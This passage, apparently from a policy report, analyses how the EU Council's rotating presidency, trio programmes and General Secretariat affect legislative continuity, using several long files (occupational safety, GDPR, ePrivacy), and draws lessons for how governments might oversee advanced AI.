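If half of a batch of proposals would still have been pending after some number of days under the old system, a hazard ratio of 1.51 means that 35% would still be pending (0.5 to the power of 1.51). It does not mean that laws passed 51% faster. The ratio fell to 1.38, which would leave 38% pending, after Van Gruisen added controls for the chair's size and experience, the political distance between successive chairs, the financial crisis, the amount of legislation and whether a proposal came in a trio's last three months.

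He also looked at political conflict, which tends to slow the Council down. He measured it as the squared distance on a left-right scale between the two governments whose votes are pivotal under the voting rule. Before 2007, each extra unit of conflict multiplied the rate of agreement by 0.97. From 2007, the interaction term multiplies it by a further 1.03, giving a combined factor of 0.999. In a half-year with ten units more conflict than average, the rate of agreement would have been about 26% lower under the old system (0.97¹⁰ is 0.74), but only about 1% lower under the trio.

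Van Gruisen's explanation is that three dissimilar governments reach compromises among themselves before a proposal comes up, and the other governments find these easier to accept. This may apply less well to the current trio of Ireland, Lithuania and Greece, which the IIEA describes as three small maritime states. They differ in region and length of membership, but none can speak for the large countries in advance.

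### How well the result holds up

The 16% estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.10, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a 31% shorter wait to a 2% longer one, and the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. When van Gruisen instead used ordinary least squares on the logarithms of the monthly averages, the effect was similar in size but not statistically significant. He prefers his main model because it works better with only 59 monthly averages. He also plotted a narrower window of 18 months on each side, but all the estimates in his tables use the wider one.

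In January 2007, Bulgaria and Romania also joined the EU, and the threshold for a qualified majority rose from 232 of 321 votes to 255 of 345, or from about 72% to 74%. Both changes should have slowed agreement, so on their own they would make a real gain from the trio look smaller. Germany's presidency is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a large and experienced presidency might speed up the Council by itself. Van Gruisen replies that waiting times should then have risen again when Germany left the chair, and they did not. That is a reasonable answer, since his 30 months after the change cover five presidencies. But Germany may still have had some influence after its term, because officials told Vieira and Kajnč Lange that it went on monitoring the programme while its partners held the chair.

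The survival model gives far more precise estimates, but its trio variable only records whether a proposal arrived before or after January 2007. Every law after that date fell under a trio, so there is no comparison group, and anything else that sped up the Council between 2007 and 2012 could account for part of the 1.51. The most obvious candidate is the growing habit of making early deals with the Parliament. Van Gruisen repeated the analysis using only laws under the consultation procedure, which allows no such deals, and the result held. Still, the drop from 1.51 to 1.38 shows that the estimate depends on the choice of controls, and a missing control might lower it further.

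One of those controls also fits badly with the idea that rotation itself causes delay. If laws slow down when a new chair wants different things, they should take longer when the political gap between one chair and the next is wide. Van Gruisen estimates a hazard ratio of 1.02 for this gap, which means slightly faster agreement, though this result too is significant only at the 10% level. Changes of priority may do less damage than reformers thought. It seems more likely that the left-right scale is a poor guide to priorities, since Vaznonytė found that priorities depend mainly on how much an issue matters to the government in office.

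The same scale limits how far his finding about conflict applies to AI. Van Gruisen also measured conflict by governments' views on European integration and by their contributions to the EU budget, and found no effect with either measure. Governments' disagreements over AI probably have as much to do with whether they have AI companies to protect as with left and right. A trio might defuse those disagreements too, but his data cannot show whether it would.

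The larger limitation of Van Gruisen's result is that it concerns speed rather than steady attention. He writes that it does not necessarily mean that trio members have more consistent priorities. He measured how long the Council took over proposals it had received, so his figures would not change if ministers stopped discussing a subject on which no proposal was pending. The Council could agree a telecommunications law two months sooner and ignore advanced AI for the following year, and his measure would record only an improvement. It also does not cover the period after a law comes into force, when most of the work of oversight begins. Häge's estimates of meeting time do measure attention, but they pool the years before and after 2007, so they cannot show whether trios have made it steadier.

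### What the members do for each other

Interviews give a better idea of what a trio does between one chair and the next. Vieira and Kajnč Lange conducted 40 interviews with officials from Germany, Portugal, Slovenia and the Brussels institutions to study how the first trio handled "policy coherence for development", the principle that the EU should consider poor countries when it makes policy on trade, migration and other subjects. The principle is a useful case for studying trios because it involves many working parties and had suffered from constantly changing presidency priorities.

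Germany, Portugal and Slovenia wrote a separate development programme to go with their general one and divided the subjects among themselves. Germany took energy and aid effectiveness, Portugal took fragile states and migration, and Slovenia took women and children in armed conflict. All three agreed to concentrate on Africa. Some of this took hard bargaining. Portugal wanted to promote legal migration, which Germany had reservations about, while Germany wanted to extend the EU's migration policy to its eastern neighbours. Each eventually supported the other's aim.

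The three governments kept cooperating after they had drafted the programme. Their senior officials met before Council meetings and asked each other to speak at chosen points in the discussion. Slovenia had no development experts to spare, so its partners sent some. When Germany's term ended, German officials travelled to Lisbon with a paper on what they had achieved and what had gone wrong, and Portuguese officials later did the same for Slovenia. The three never opposed each other in the working parties, but a Slovenian official said their positions "could not be more different" once the 18 months were over.

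An official in the Council's Secretariat told the researchers that coherence and continuity had clearly improved, but many of the interviewees were judging their own work. Vieira and Kajnč Lange call the policy results "rather modest" and conclude that the trio had hardly more impact on the principle than earlier presidencies that had not worked as a trio. This was partly because the Commission and the Parliament also had to act, and member states disagreed about how much the principle mattered. Still, the case suggests that a trio can pass the test of attention, and do fairly well on memory, without changing the substance much.

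Trio programmes helped mostly with managing the Council's business. According to *The belittled trio*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), that is also most of what the Lisbon Treaty left to the rotating chair.

Not every trio has worked this well. Vieira and Kajnč Lange mention reports that the second one (France, the Czech Republic and Sweden) was dysfunctional. This fits poorly with van Gruisen's explanation, because the French and Czech terms fall within the 30 months in which he found faster agreement. Either a written programme helps even when the three governments get on badly, or something other than cooperation sped up agreement. Batory and Puetter studied the next trio, Spain, Belgium and Hungary, the first under the Lisbon Treaty. The treaty left so much open that the three had to devise their own way of working. Van Gruisen's list of studies of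 collective leadership also includes Jensen and Nedergaard's *Uno, Duo, Trio?* (2014), which has "Varieties of Trio Presidencies" in its subtitle.

Practice thus depends a good deal on who is in the trio. Raik (2015), in *The 'Trio Presidency' of the Council of the European Union*, is more positive about the arrangement. She traced how governments prepared the programmes from 2007 to 2012 and concluded that continuity had improved. She credits the formal programme, the presidencies' political will to cooperate, and guidance from the Secretariat. Raik worked at Estonia's permanent representation to the EU, so she had inside knowledge of the process and was perhaps sympathetic to it. Even on her account, the programme is only one of three causes, and a government can't promise that its successor will be willing to cooperate.

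Voting records offer some evidence that the effect extends beyond the country in the chair. In *Voting Behavior in the Council of the European Union*, van Gruisen, Vangerven and Crombez found that trio members are more likely to vote for laws, and that holding the chair adds nothing further. Trio members could be more willing because they have power over the agenda or because they want their turn to look successful. A government concerned with its record should vote yes most often during its own six months, so the lack of an additional chair effect favours the agenda explanation. The study measures how likely a member is to vote in favour, not how often the three agree, so it does not show that they vote alike on disputed laws.

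Germany, Portugal and Slovenia formed a trio again from July 2020 to December 2021, and this time the pandemic gave them a common task. *EU Trio Rewind* (2022), by the Belgrade think tank CEP, recounts that the Commission made a European health union its official policy in 2020 and that the three had to take the resulting laws through the Council. Working on the same laws may hold a trio together better than sharing a programme.

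### AI in the programmes

The current trio's programme, the Council of the EU's *Eighteen-month programme of the Council* (2026), circulated as a draft on 10 June 2026. It mentions AI six times in 18 pages. The previous programme, from Poland, Denmark and Cyprus, was the Council of the EU's *Taking forward the Strategic Agenda* (2024), which mentions AI four times in nine pages.

| Subject | Poland, Denmark, Cyprus (January 2025 to June 2026) | Ireland, Lithuania, Greece (July 2026 to December 2027) |
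|---|---|---|
| Global rules and standards on AI | Advance the EU's leading role | Same promise, in nearly the same words |
| Research and industry | AI on a list of key sectors, plus investment in AI | AI on a shorter list of key sectors |
| AI at work | Benefits and challenges for workers and businesses | No mention |
| Security and policing | No mention of AI | "Trusted and ethical" AI linked to cybersecurity, and AI tools against criminal networks |
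| Health and tourism | No mention of AI | Use of AI in both |
| AI Act, AI Board, AI Office | No mention | No mention |

The new trio programme repeats the previous one's promise about global rules almost unchanged, and it keeps AI on the list of sectors in which Europe wants industrial strength. But a government could keep both promises without scheduling any extra meetings. The previous programme's only passage about AI's effects on people at work has been dropped without explanation. The three new governments may think the subject is being handled well elsewhere, or they may care about it less.

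The trio programme of Poland, Denmark and Cyprus understandably doesn't mention the AI Act. Trio programmes cover the Council's work, and once the Council and the Parliament had adopted the Act, applying it became mainly a job for the Commission, national authorities and the AI Board. The programme's failure to anticipate changes to the Act is harder to excuse. In November 2025, eleven months after the three countries had settled their programme, the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The programme came closest to covering this with a general promise to reduce the regulatory burden on businesses. Eighteen months is a long time to plan ahead in this field, so a programme specific enough to guide a chair on AI would probably need revising halfway through.

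Ireland's own plans are much more concrete. In its *Policy Programme* (2026), the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU undertakes to hold an AI summit on the technology's opportunities and to support safe and effective AI in health through sharing health data. It aims to agree the Digital Omnibus package with the Parliament by the end of 2026. The passage on that package covers data rules, other digital legislation and cyber incident reporting, but does not mention the AI Act. Ireland also plans to submit a progress report on the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposal to expand Europe's computing capacity.

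A progress report tells ministers how far the talks have got, so Ireland evidently expects to hand this file on unfinished. The joint programme does not mention the proposal, though one would expect it to cover this situation. Lithuania will inherit the file, but the programme does not commit it to spending any particular amount of time on it.

The deadline for the Digital Omnibus package has a firmer basis than the trio's joint programme. It comes from the One Europe, One Market Roadmap, which the Council, the Commission and the Parliament agreed in April 2026. If Ireland misses the date, the Commission and the Parliament, which do not rotate with the Council's chair, can hold Lithuania to the commitment. The joint programme mentions the same agenda only in passing and sets no dates for its AI items. A chair with other priorities would probably find a dated promise to the Parliament harder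 to ignore than a theme it shares with two other governments.

None of the six AI passages in the current programme concerns advanced models or the risks specific to them. If Lithuania's working party chairs never discussed the subject in the first half of 2027, Ireland and Greece could not cite any sentence in the programme that called for such a discussion.

The first trio's separate development programme is a useful precedent. Ireland, Lithuania and Greece could write a similar one for AI, in which each country took responsibility for particular questions, such as how the Council keeps up with the abilities of new models, and briefed its successor in person at the end of its term. The 2006 and 2009 rules allow this because they set a minimum for cooperation but no maximum. Such a programme would probably help with the two handovers within the trio, but Italy would take the chair at the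 head of a new trio on 1 January 2028 with no obligation to continue any of it.

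## What secretariats carry from one chair to the next

Irish officials will stop chairing the Council's working parties on 31 December 2026, but the Secretariat officials who sit beside them will stay on to work with the Lithuanian chairs in January. Much of the work they help hand over is unfinished. According to ELIAMEP (2026), a Greek think tank, Cyprus managed about 250 legislative and political files in the first half of 2026, and by the presidency's own count more than 120 reached a concrete outcome. Some of those outcomes, such as a mandate to negotiate with the Parliament, are only steps towards a law, so Ireland probably took over at least half of the files on the day its presidency began.

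### One file on 1 January

The Cloud and AI Development Act, which Ireland expects to hand on unfinished, is a good file to follow. The General Secretariat of the Council's *Handbook of the Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2018), which has no legal force, describes the usual handover. An incoming presidency contacts the Secretariat three or four years ahead, starts work on its agendas at least nine months before its term, and presents its calendar of ministerial meetings seven months before. For Lithuania, the last two steps fell in April and June 2026, so its calendar was due before Ireland took the chair.

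From eight weeks before the changeover, the incoming chairs of Coreper can attend the briefings that prepare the current chairs for each meeting. Their colleagues can observe trilogues. Secretariat officials also write a background note on each file, covering the state of the talks, the open issues and the deadlines.

Lithuania inherits the draft law in whatever state Ireland leaves it. Secretariat officials and the Council's Legal Service help write the chair's compromise texts, so the same people may work on the Irish version in December and the Lithuanian one in January. A working party takes no votes or final decisions, so the new chair can reopen any clause. In practice, a Lithuanian chair who did so would be arguing about a text that the Secretariat's officials know much better than the chair does.

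The record of what each government wants is patchier. Secretariat officials take notes and analyse the delegations' views, and governments often send written comments. But a working party doesn't normally need a formal account of its discussion, because the next compromise text serves instead. If a clause on access to computing power were dropped in October, the new draft would show the deletion but not necessarily who had objected or why.

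The Secretariat also gives chairs the most written help at the stages where the fewest technical details remain open. It writes the chair a brief on every item that Coreper or the ministers discuss, with advice on tactics and the elements of a possible compromise. Chairs of ordinary working parties usually get no such brief. Officials are still negotiating the Cloud and AI Development Act, so its Lithuanian chair will depend more on the background note and on conversations with people who attended the earlier negotiations.

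Legal advice should change least from one chair to the next. The Legal Service is part of the Secretariat but gives its opinions independently, and its lawyers attend meetings at every level. A lawyer who told the Irish chair that a clause exceeded the EU's powers would tell the Lithuanian chair the same, though much of this advice is given only orally. The calendar is less stable, because each new presidency controls it from its first day.

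The file would be more secure if the Council had already agreed a mandate for talks with the Parliament. A Council speaker told the Public Affairs Council (2026), an American association of lobbyists and corporate affairs staff, that these negotiations center on a "four-column table". The table normally shows the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position and the Council's mandate side by side, with the compromise text in the fourth column. The mandate rests on instructions from national capitals, so a new chair who disliked it would have to persuade the other governments to change it. Lithuania can much more easily drop an Irish idea from a working party draft.

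Since 2002, a delegate of the next presidency has also been able to chair working party meetings on a file that will mostly be handled in the next term. Under this rule, Lithuania could have started chairing the discussions on the Cloud and AI Development Act in the autumn. Some Council committees have chairs that don't rotate. According to the Council of the EU's 2026 committee list, the Secretariat chairs the Security Committee, and the committee on research and innovation policy has an elected or appointed chair.

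### How much the officials steer

The Council's Secretariat began as something close to a registry. According to *General Secretariat*, by the CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, it wrote up meetings and sent out notice of the Council's decisions, then grew into an adviser as its officials gained expertise. In 1979 the Three Wise Men criticised bad presidencies in their report and asked for more administrative support for the chair. In September 1980, after governments had rotated the chair for 28 years, the Council strengthened the Secretariat to improve the continuity and coordination of its work, and defined the Secretariat's purpose for the first time.

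Only a small share of the Council secretariat's staff carry its institutional memory. *Managing institutional transformation in the European Union* (Vanhoonacker and Christiansen, 2025) reports that the secretariat had about 3,120 employees in August 2022, of whom only 334 were policy advisers. The Council has about 200 working parties and committees, so there are fewer than two advisers for each. The Council can lose much of a file's history when one adviser changes jobs, even if the chair stays the same.

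Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, explains why such a staff is valuable to a chair. Chairs have four kinds of information that other governments lack or could get only at some cost:

- how far each government is really willing to move, which they learn in private talks
- the technical content of the subject
- the rules of procedure
- how much they themselves influenced a deal they negotiated with outsiders on the group's behalf

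Chairs usually get their technical and procedural knowledge from a secretariat, so that knowledge can survive a change of chair. Private information from governments is harder to pass on. Governments tell the chair their real limits because they trust it to use the information carefully, and they may not want its successor to know them. Lithuania may therefore have to repeat some of the private conversations Ireland held as chair.

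Tallberg's article sets out a theory without testing it. Tallberg (2004), in *The Power of the Presidency*, applied an earlier version to two cases, Germany's chairing of the EU's Agenda 2000 budget talks in 1999 and France's chairing of the treaty negotiations in 2000. He argued that in both cases the chair helped governments reach agreement and influenced who gained from it. Germany and France have large administrations, so neither case is a good guide to a chair that depends heavily on the Secretariat.

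Vanhoonacker and Christiansen give technical knowledge less weight than Tallberg does. They studied the years from 2010 to 2023 through documents and anonymous interviews with senior officials, and concluded that the Secretariat is indispensable mainly because its staff know the procedures, the politics and the available instruments. Knowing what is in the laws matters much less. Both accounts can be right, because Tallberg had in mind secretariats that specialise in one subject, such as a trade or environmental regime, whereas the Council's 334 advisers cover everything from fisheries to sanctions.

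The Secretariat's main weakness as a keeper of AI policy is its limited technical knowledge. Its officials could tell a Lithuanian chair exactly what governments said about computing power in October, but they would be much less able to say whether a model released in December had made that discussion out of date. The chair would need the Commission or national experts for that.

The best evidence that officials can influence outcomes comes from treaty negotiations, where one would expect governments to leave them little room. As Vanhoonacker and Christiansen recount, Beach (2004) studied the talks that produced the Amsterdam and Nice treaties. He found that Secretariat officials wanted stronger EU institutions, especially a stronger Council, and affected the results by helping governments to compromise. Their influence was large in the Amsterdam talks of 1996–97, when they had expertise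 that governments needed, a reputation as trusted assistants and the sense to work quietly. It was much smaller in the Nice talks of 2000. They persuaded Portugal, then in the chair, to take up a change that no government was pushing for, but little came of it.

Vanhoonacker and Christiansen also studied what happened when the European Council stopped rotating its chair in 2009. The Secretariat probably gained influence, even though a full-time president with personal advisers might have been expected to need it less than a prime minister with six months in the job. The new president had no national administration to call on, and needed staff who could remember past negotiations and write a detailed brief at short notice. The president's office was also on the same corridor as some of the senior officials. A permanent chair therefore seems to make a secretariat more useful, which matters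 for any AI body that hopes to save money by having only one of them.

### Do small states lean on it more?

Small states have more reason to depend on the Secretariat. Cyprus had to chair most of the same meetings as Germany with a far smaller civil service, and Slovenia had to borrow development experts from its trio partners in 2008. A Secretariat official can join a presidency's own team to help it prepare and run its term. Vanhoonacker and Christiansen add that enlargement has made every presidency more dependent, because turns come less often and the subjects have become more complicated.

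The evidence that small states use the Secretariat more is indirect. Beach's comparison suggests they do, because officials had the most influence in 1996–97, when Ireland and the Netherlands were among the chairs, and less in 2000, when France chaired the final talks. But both periods had large and small chairs, with Italy also chairing in 1996 and Portugal in 2000, and the subjects differed. The Secretariat also seems to have drafted a good deal for France. Chairing is a heavier burden for small administrations but doesn't make their presidencies noticeably worse, which would fit the idea that the Secretariat makes up the difference, though trio partners might do so too.

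If small states do depend more on the Secretariat, its quality matters most when a country with few AI specialists takes the chair. In 2027, a secretariat without technical knowledge would help Lithuania and Greece run smooth meetings, but it would not help them notice that a meeting was about the wrong question.

### Three bodies that waited

Other bodies with rotating chairs worked for years without a permanent staff. The Antarctic Treaty system, through which governments jointly manage the continent, went the longest. For more than four decades after the treaty took effect in 1961, whichever government hosted a meeting also provided its secretariat. A permanent office opened in Buenos Aires in September 2004, after a long dispute over its location in which Britain opposed Argentina's bid until 2001.

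The office gave the treaty's members a central archive and, later, an electronic system for exchanging required information about their activities. These improved record-keeping but give the office no power over a government that files late. Members still adopt measures by consensus.

The Arctic Council, a forum of eight Arctic states founded in 1996, changes its chair every two years, and its founding declaration made secretariat support rotate as well. Norway, Denmark and Sweden shared an office in Tromsø during their three successive terms, from 2006 to 2013, an arrangement close to a trio with its own staff. It evidently worked well enough for the other governments to want a shared office too, and in 2013 all eight replaced it with a permanent secretariat in the same city.

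In March 2022, the Arctic Council's other seven members stopped attending meetings because Russia, which held the chair, had invaded Ukraine. The permanent secretariat could not keep the council's work going on its own. Some projects resumed that June without Russia, but only because the seven governments decided to resume them. During such a break, a secretariat can do little more than preserve the files so that work is easier to restart.

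APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies founded in 1989, has had a permanent secretariat in Singapore since 1993. Until 2010, the executive director came from the economy hosting that year's meetings, so the secretariat got a new head every January. APEC then switched to a director with a fixed term of several years. An AI body with a permanent secretariat but a new director every year would keep its records but have few senior people who remembered why they were written.

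These histories show that governments came to want a permanent staff, which is weaker evidence of its value than a measured improvement would be. Membership, workload and politics changed in all three bodies over the same years, so one can't credit their secretariats with much beyond better records and steadier administration. The Council's history supports the same conclusion, since governments strengthened its Secretariat in 1980 but were still looking for ways to improve continuity two decades later, first with multi-year programmes and then with the trio.

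### What the staff can't decide, and what they want

According to the Council of the EU's *Secretary-General*, the head of the Secretariat is supposed to ensure "the continuity, progress, and coherence of the Council's work". The Secretariat's officials have few powers to do this. They cannot make formal proposals, and they can intervene in meetings and negotiations only through the chair. They can remind a Lithuanian chair that the working party has not discussed advanced AI since the summer, and they can prepare a paper on it. But even an excellent paper will go undiscussed if the chair would rather spend the time on cybersecurity.

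The same limit appeared after the Lisbon Treaty, even with a long-serving chair. Vanhoonacker and Christiansen describe how Catherine Ashton, the first High Representative to chair the EU's foreign ministers, initially refused to contribute to the Council's 18-month programme. Secretariat officials kept drafting it with the three rotating presidencies and inviting Ashton's staff, who often did not come. The programme for July 2011 to December 2012 had no section on foreign and security policy. The officials' patience eventually brought more cooperation from her staff, but this took longer than a whole presidency.

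Officials had more success when their own service was at stake. Ashton wanted the European External Action Service, the EU's new diplomatic service, to have its own meeting rooms, interpreters and lawyers, separate from the Secretariat's. The Secretariat argued that the Council had to remain a single institution, and it kept control of the rooms and interpreters. The diplomatic service got a small legal unit for everyday questions but had to rely on the Council's and the Commission's lawyers for anything substantial.

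Most governments sided with the Secretariat because they feared that a foreign ministers' council with its own procedures would weaken their control. The officials' interest therefore coincided with the Council's, and it is hard to know what would have happened if the two had conflicted. Interviews with the officials don't settle this, because people who have defended their own service are likely to say they were defending the institution. But Vanhoonacker and Christiansen point out that secretariat officials tend to play down their influence, since it depends on staying out of sight.

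For AI, a self-interested secretariat would be a smaller danger than a captured regulator. The Council's officials fought over rooms, lawyers and the unity of the institution, and no company would pay much to influence those disputes. But a secretariat also chooses which past decisions to mention in a brief and which compromise to draft first. Those choices matter more when the chair knows little about the subject, and few ministers or ambassadors know much about what the latest models can do.

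### Where to put it

The easiest arrangement is for the current host state to act as the secretariat, since members don't have to agree on a budget, a seat or a staff. The Antarctic Treaty's members worked that way for 43 years. It suits a body that meets occasionally and deals with slow-moving matters. If a body overseeing advanced AI did the same, its records would move to a new country at every change of chair, and the officials who could explain them would go back to other work.

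Placing the secretariat inside the authority that enforces the rules solves the problem of technical knowledge, because the people who prepare the meetings work alongside those who read companies' safety documents and question their engineers. The EU chose this arrangement for the AI Board, whose secretariat is the AI Office. But the members then rely on the authority for their agendas, briefings and minutes, even though they may want to question its work. If its staff had overlooked a warning about a model, their own colleagues would be writing the paper on what went wrong, and even an honest paper could be kinder than an outsider's.

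A neutral body such as the Council's Secretariat has no enforcement record to defend, and governments of every kind can trust it with their positions. It would need to recruit people who understand model evaluations, because even with a good archive, generalists can't tell which part of an earlier explanation no longer holds. It would also depend on the enforcing authority for confidential information about companies, which the authority could be slow to share.

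Dijkstra (2008) traced the Council Secretariat's role in EU foreign policy from 1970 and found that it grew a great deal after 1999, when governments gave the Secretariat political and military tasks. Governments wanted their own staff, rather than the Commission, to do this sensitive work. After the Lisbon Treaty, 411 of the Secretariat's employees, including about 38% of its policy staff, moved to the new diplomatic service. That service now provides most of the chairs and the expertise, but Secretariat officials still take the notes at the meetings it chairs.

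The same division could work for AI. The enforcing authority would supply the technical briefings, and a neutral staff would keep the minutes, the archive and the legal advice. This arrangement would cost more, and companies would object to a second set of officials seeing their confidential documents. Some of that objection would be reasonable, since each additional copy would need protection.

How long staff stay matters, wherever they are based. Vanhoonacker and Christiansen report that diplomats on loan from national governments made up an estimated two-thirds of the EU's diplomatic service by 2024, twice the planned share. They worry that national interests will crowd out a European view. An AI secretariat with the same mix would also risk losing expertise when officials on loan went home. Its permanent staff would have to learn enough from each of them to scrutinize the next version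 of a model without the person who had examined the last one.

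## Laws that passed through many presidencies

Most EU laws take longer to negotiate than any country holds the Council presidency. Bressanelli, Koop and Reh (2026), in *In the shadow of the European Council*, calculated that laws the Council and the Parliament passed together between 1999 and 2024 took 639 days on average, and that one in ten took more than three years. The presidency changes hands about every 183 days, so an average law goes through three or four handovers.

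Handovers of the Council presidency mattered less when the Council agreed on proposals faster. According to Häge's figures, as van Gruisen reports them, the Council took an average of 145 days to reach a first agreement in 1976 and 430 days in 2006. If agreement took 145 days, there was about a four-in-five chance that the chair would change in that time. Over 430 days, the chair would change two or three times.

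Rotation can't have caused this increase by itself, because presidencies lasted six months throughout. Over the same thirty years, the EU grew from nine members to 25. The choice of years also exaggerates the trend a little, since 2006 was the slowest year and the average fell back to about 300 days for proposals from 2007. But slower negotiations exposed each law to more changes of chair, and each change can cause delay. *The rotating Council presidency hinders legislative continuity in the Council* (Warntjen, 2013) describes how momentum disappears, information goes out of date and half-made compromises fade. The new chair may also try to build a majority differently.

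### Four long files

Four proposals show how a single subject can pass through many presidencies. One dealt with workplace safety, and another became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A third, the ePrivacy Regulation, would have covered the confidentiality of online communications, and the fourth concerns online images of child sexual abuse. The table counts presidencies from the one in office when the Commission made each proposal.

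| File | Proposal | Council's position | Presidencies up to that position | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational safety | July 1994 | Four positions, from November 2000 to December 2004 | 13 for the first, 21 for the last | Four directives, which became law between 2002 and 2006 |
| GDPR | January 2012 | June 2015 | 7 | Law since April 2016, in the ninth presidency |
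| ePrivacy Regulation | January 2017 | February 2021 | 9 | The Commission gave it up in 2025, in the 17th presidency |
| Online child sexual abuse | May 2022 | November 2025 | 8 | Talks with the Parliament continue, in the tenth presidency |

This section covers these four files because they took so long, so they can't show how often rotation does harm. Researchers have little to write about when a law goes through three chairs without trouble, and the Council agreed to about nine in ten of the proposals it received between 1976 and 2007. These cases can still help show how much of a long delay comes from the change of chair and how much from something else.

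### Occupational safety

The Commission's 1994 proposal, a revision of an earlier text, set limits on workers' exposure to noise, vibration, electromagnetic fields and optical radiation, such as laser light. From January 1995 to December 1998, eight countries chaired the Council in turn, and the Council did no work on the proposal.

Warntjen (2013), in *Overcoming Gridlock*, asked whether the proposal advanced when the country holding the presidency cared about the subject. He counted the subject as a priority for countries with strict national regulation, a large machinery industry, or both, rather than relying on presidency programmes. He reasoned that a country with strict rules wants the same rules everywhere, because its companies otherwise compete with firms that spend less on safety. Countries that export a lot of machinery also gain from one set of rules.

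To rank the countries, he started from an earlier comparison that sorted them into low, medium and high standards. He then checked it against the share of international labour conventions each country had ratified, its delays in writing six EU social laws into national law, and surveys of workers' exposure to noise, vibration and radiation. These measures mostly agreed with the earlier comparison, with some exceptions. Denmark, one of the leaders, had ratified 41% of the conventions, while Spain, which was notorious for its weak laws, had ratified 64%. The literature rated Ireland and Italy as laggards, but they scored near the top on several of the measures, so he drew no conclusion from their terms.

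He then used Council records to count the working party's meetings on the file under each presidency and to note any new proposals or compromises. He also interviewed the three officials most directly involved. The Council worked on the subject during the 12 presidencies from January 1999 to December 2004, and his table lists 34 working party meetings. Germany, Finland, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands, the clearest leaders, held 23 of them, and the other seven presidencies held 11.

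Individual terms varied even more. Sweden held nine meetings on noise in the first half of 2001 and got ministers to agree before its term ended. Spain held none a year later. Greece, which ranks as a laggard, held five, although it may only have been following up a proposal that Denmark made in the last weeks of its term.

The vibration rules show how one handover can delay a law. Finland held four meetings on them in the second half of 1999, and by November ministers hoped to agree a position under Portugal, the next chair, but Portugal held only one meeting. They reached agreement in November 2000 under France, which offered higher exposure limits and a longer transition period.

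Germany had got the subject moving in January 1999, two weeks into its term, by suggesting a separate directive for each of the four hazards, starting with vibration. The EU had no rules on vibration, the link to disease was clear and the science was the most advanced. Warntjen argues that splitting a proposal can help because a narrower text offends fewer governments and is easier to understand, and because an early success makes governments more willing to work on the next part. Greece, for example, had objected to applying the noise rules to ships. Once noise had its own directive, Sweden could deal with the objection by giving ships five extra years.

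The long neglect was possible because EU procedure sets strict time limits for the later readings of a law but none for the first. Technical difficulty probably also contributed, since progress began once officials could deal with the hazards one at a time. The voting rule does not explain the delay, because the Council could have acted by qualified majority from the start.

Warntjen's measure of priority gives each country a single rank for the whole period, so it can't reflect changes between a country's presidencies. Germany also held the chair in the second half of 1994, just after the proposal arrived, and the Netherlands held it in 1997. Neither advanced the proposal, although they were the only two of the 12 members in 1994 with strict national limits on all four hazards. By 1999 Sweden and Finland had joined the EU, Germany had a new government, and the Council as a whole had moved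 to the left, which Warntjen accepts may have helped. Progress seems to have required a receptive Council as well as a keen chair.

Whether a longer term for the chair would have helped depends on which country held it. Germany might have finished all four directives sooner if it had begun a term of several years in 1999. But if a country with no interest in them had begun such a term in 1995, the neglect would have lasted the whole term, with no chance of a more willing successor after six months. Rotation delayed the vibration rules in 2000, though it had also brought Germany back to the chair in 1999.

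The Council agreed its position on the limits in the directive on electromagnetic fields within a year of the Danish proposal. But doctors and researchers warned that the limits would interfere with MRI scanning, and the EU postponed the directive twice before replacing it in 2013.

### The GDPR

Unlike the safety file, the data protection proposal was never neglected. Every presidency from 2012 worked on it, but the Council still took 41 months to reach a position. The proposal needed only a qualified majority, so no single government could veto it, but the governments disagreed about a great deal. Some wanted more freedom for their public authorities. Others disliked the "one-stop shop", which would let a company deal mainly with the data protection authority in the country of its main base. In December 2013 the Council's Legal Service questioned whether that arrangement respected people's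 right to an effective legal remedy, and officials had to rework it.

In June 2013, Ireland tried and failed to get ministers to back the central chapters of the General Data Protection Regulation. Later presidencies negotiated the text in smaller parts. Under Greece, ministers agreed the rules on sending data outside the EU in June 2014. Italy obtained agreement on companies' duties and on the public sector that autumn, and Latvia on the one-stop shop in March 2015. Each deal was provisional until governments agreed the whole text that June.

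This resembles Germany's approach to the safety proposal, except that the GDPR remained one law. Each new chair inherited partial agreements, which were firmer than a working party draft because reopening a chapter meant going back on what ministers had said in public. The method also survived a change of trio, since Greece and Italy belonged to different trios.

Outside pressure also helped. In October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, the heads of government called for timely adoption of the law and completion of the EU's digital market by 2015. Luxembourg concluded the deal with the Parliament in December 2015. Bressanelli and colleagues found that the European Council's priorities speed up laws, mainly in the early stages, but that leaders had mentioned only 14% of the 2,139 files in the dataset.

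A longer-serving chair might have saved some months. Ireland had no time left to try again after its June 2013 attempt, and Lithuania had to start with the governments' objections still fresh. But most of the disagreement was real, and the legal problem would have come up under any chair. Ireland, Lithuania, Greece, Italy, Latvia and Luxembourg chaired the Council in that order from January 2013 to December 2015, and will do so again from July 2026 to June 2029. An AI law negotiated over those three years will therefore go through the same sequence of chairs.

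### The ePrivacy Regulation

The Commission proposed the ePrivacy Regulation in January 2017 and wanted it to apply from May 2018, together with the GDPR. The Council was not obliged to meet that date and reached its position almost three years later.

Governments argued most about when companies could use data about people's communications without their consent. Ambassadors in Coreper rejected Finland's text in November 2019. Early in 2020, Croatia proposed letting companies rely on a "legitimate interest", a ground the GDPR already allowed for other data. Germany removed this in November but could not win a majority either. In January 2021, Portugal restored the permission in a narrower form, and about five weeks later it won a mandate to negotiate with the Parliament, with Germany and Austria abstaining.

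Over about a year, successive chairs added a central rule, removed it and restored it in another form. This is the clearest failure among the four files on the test of substance. The chairs were partly trying to find a majority, because each version had enough opponents to block it. Under the qualified majority rule, four or more countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. But a chair's own view also seems to have mattered. Germany removed a permission from Croatia's text and later abstained on Portugal's, which contained a similar one. This suggests that Germany had been defending a national position and not just looking for votes.

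The case for a longer-serving chair is strongest here. Someone with two and a half years in the job would have learned by 2019 which versions had no chance, and would not have had to relearn it every six months. Croatia, Germany and Portugal could all read the file, but they evidently drew different conclusions from it.

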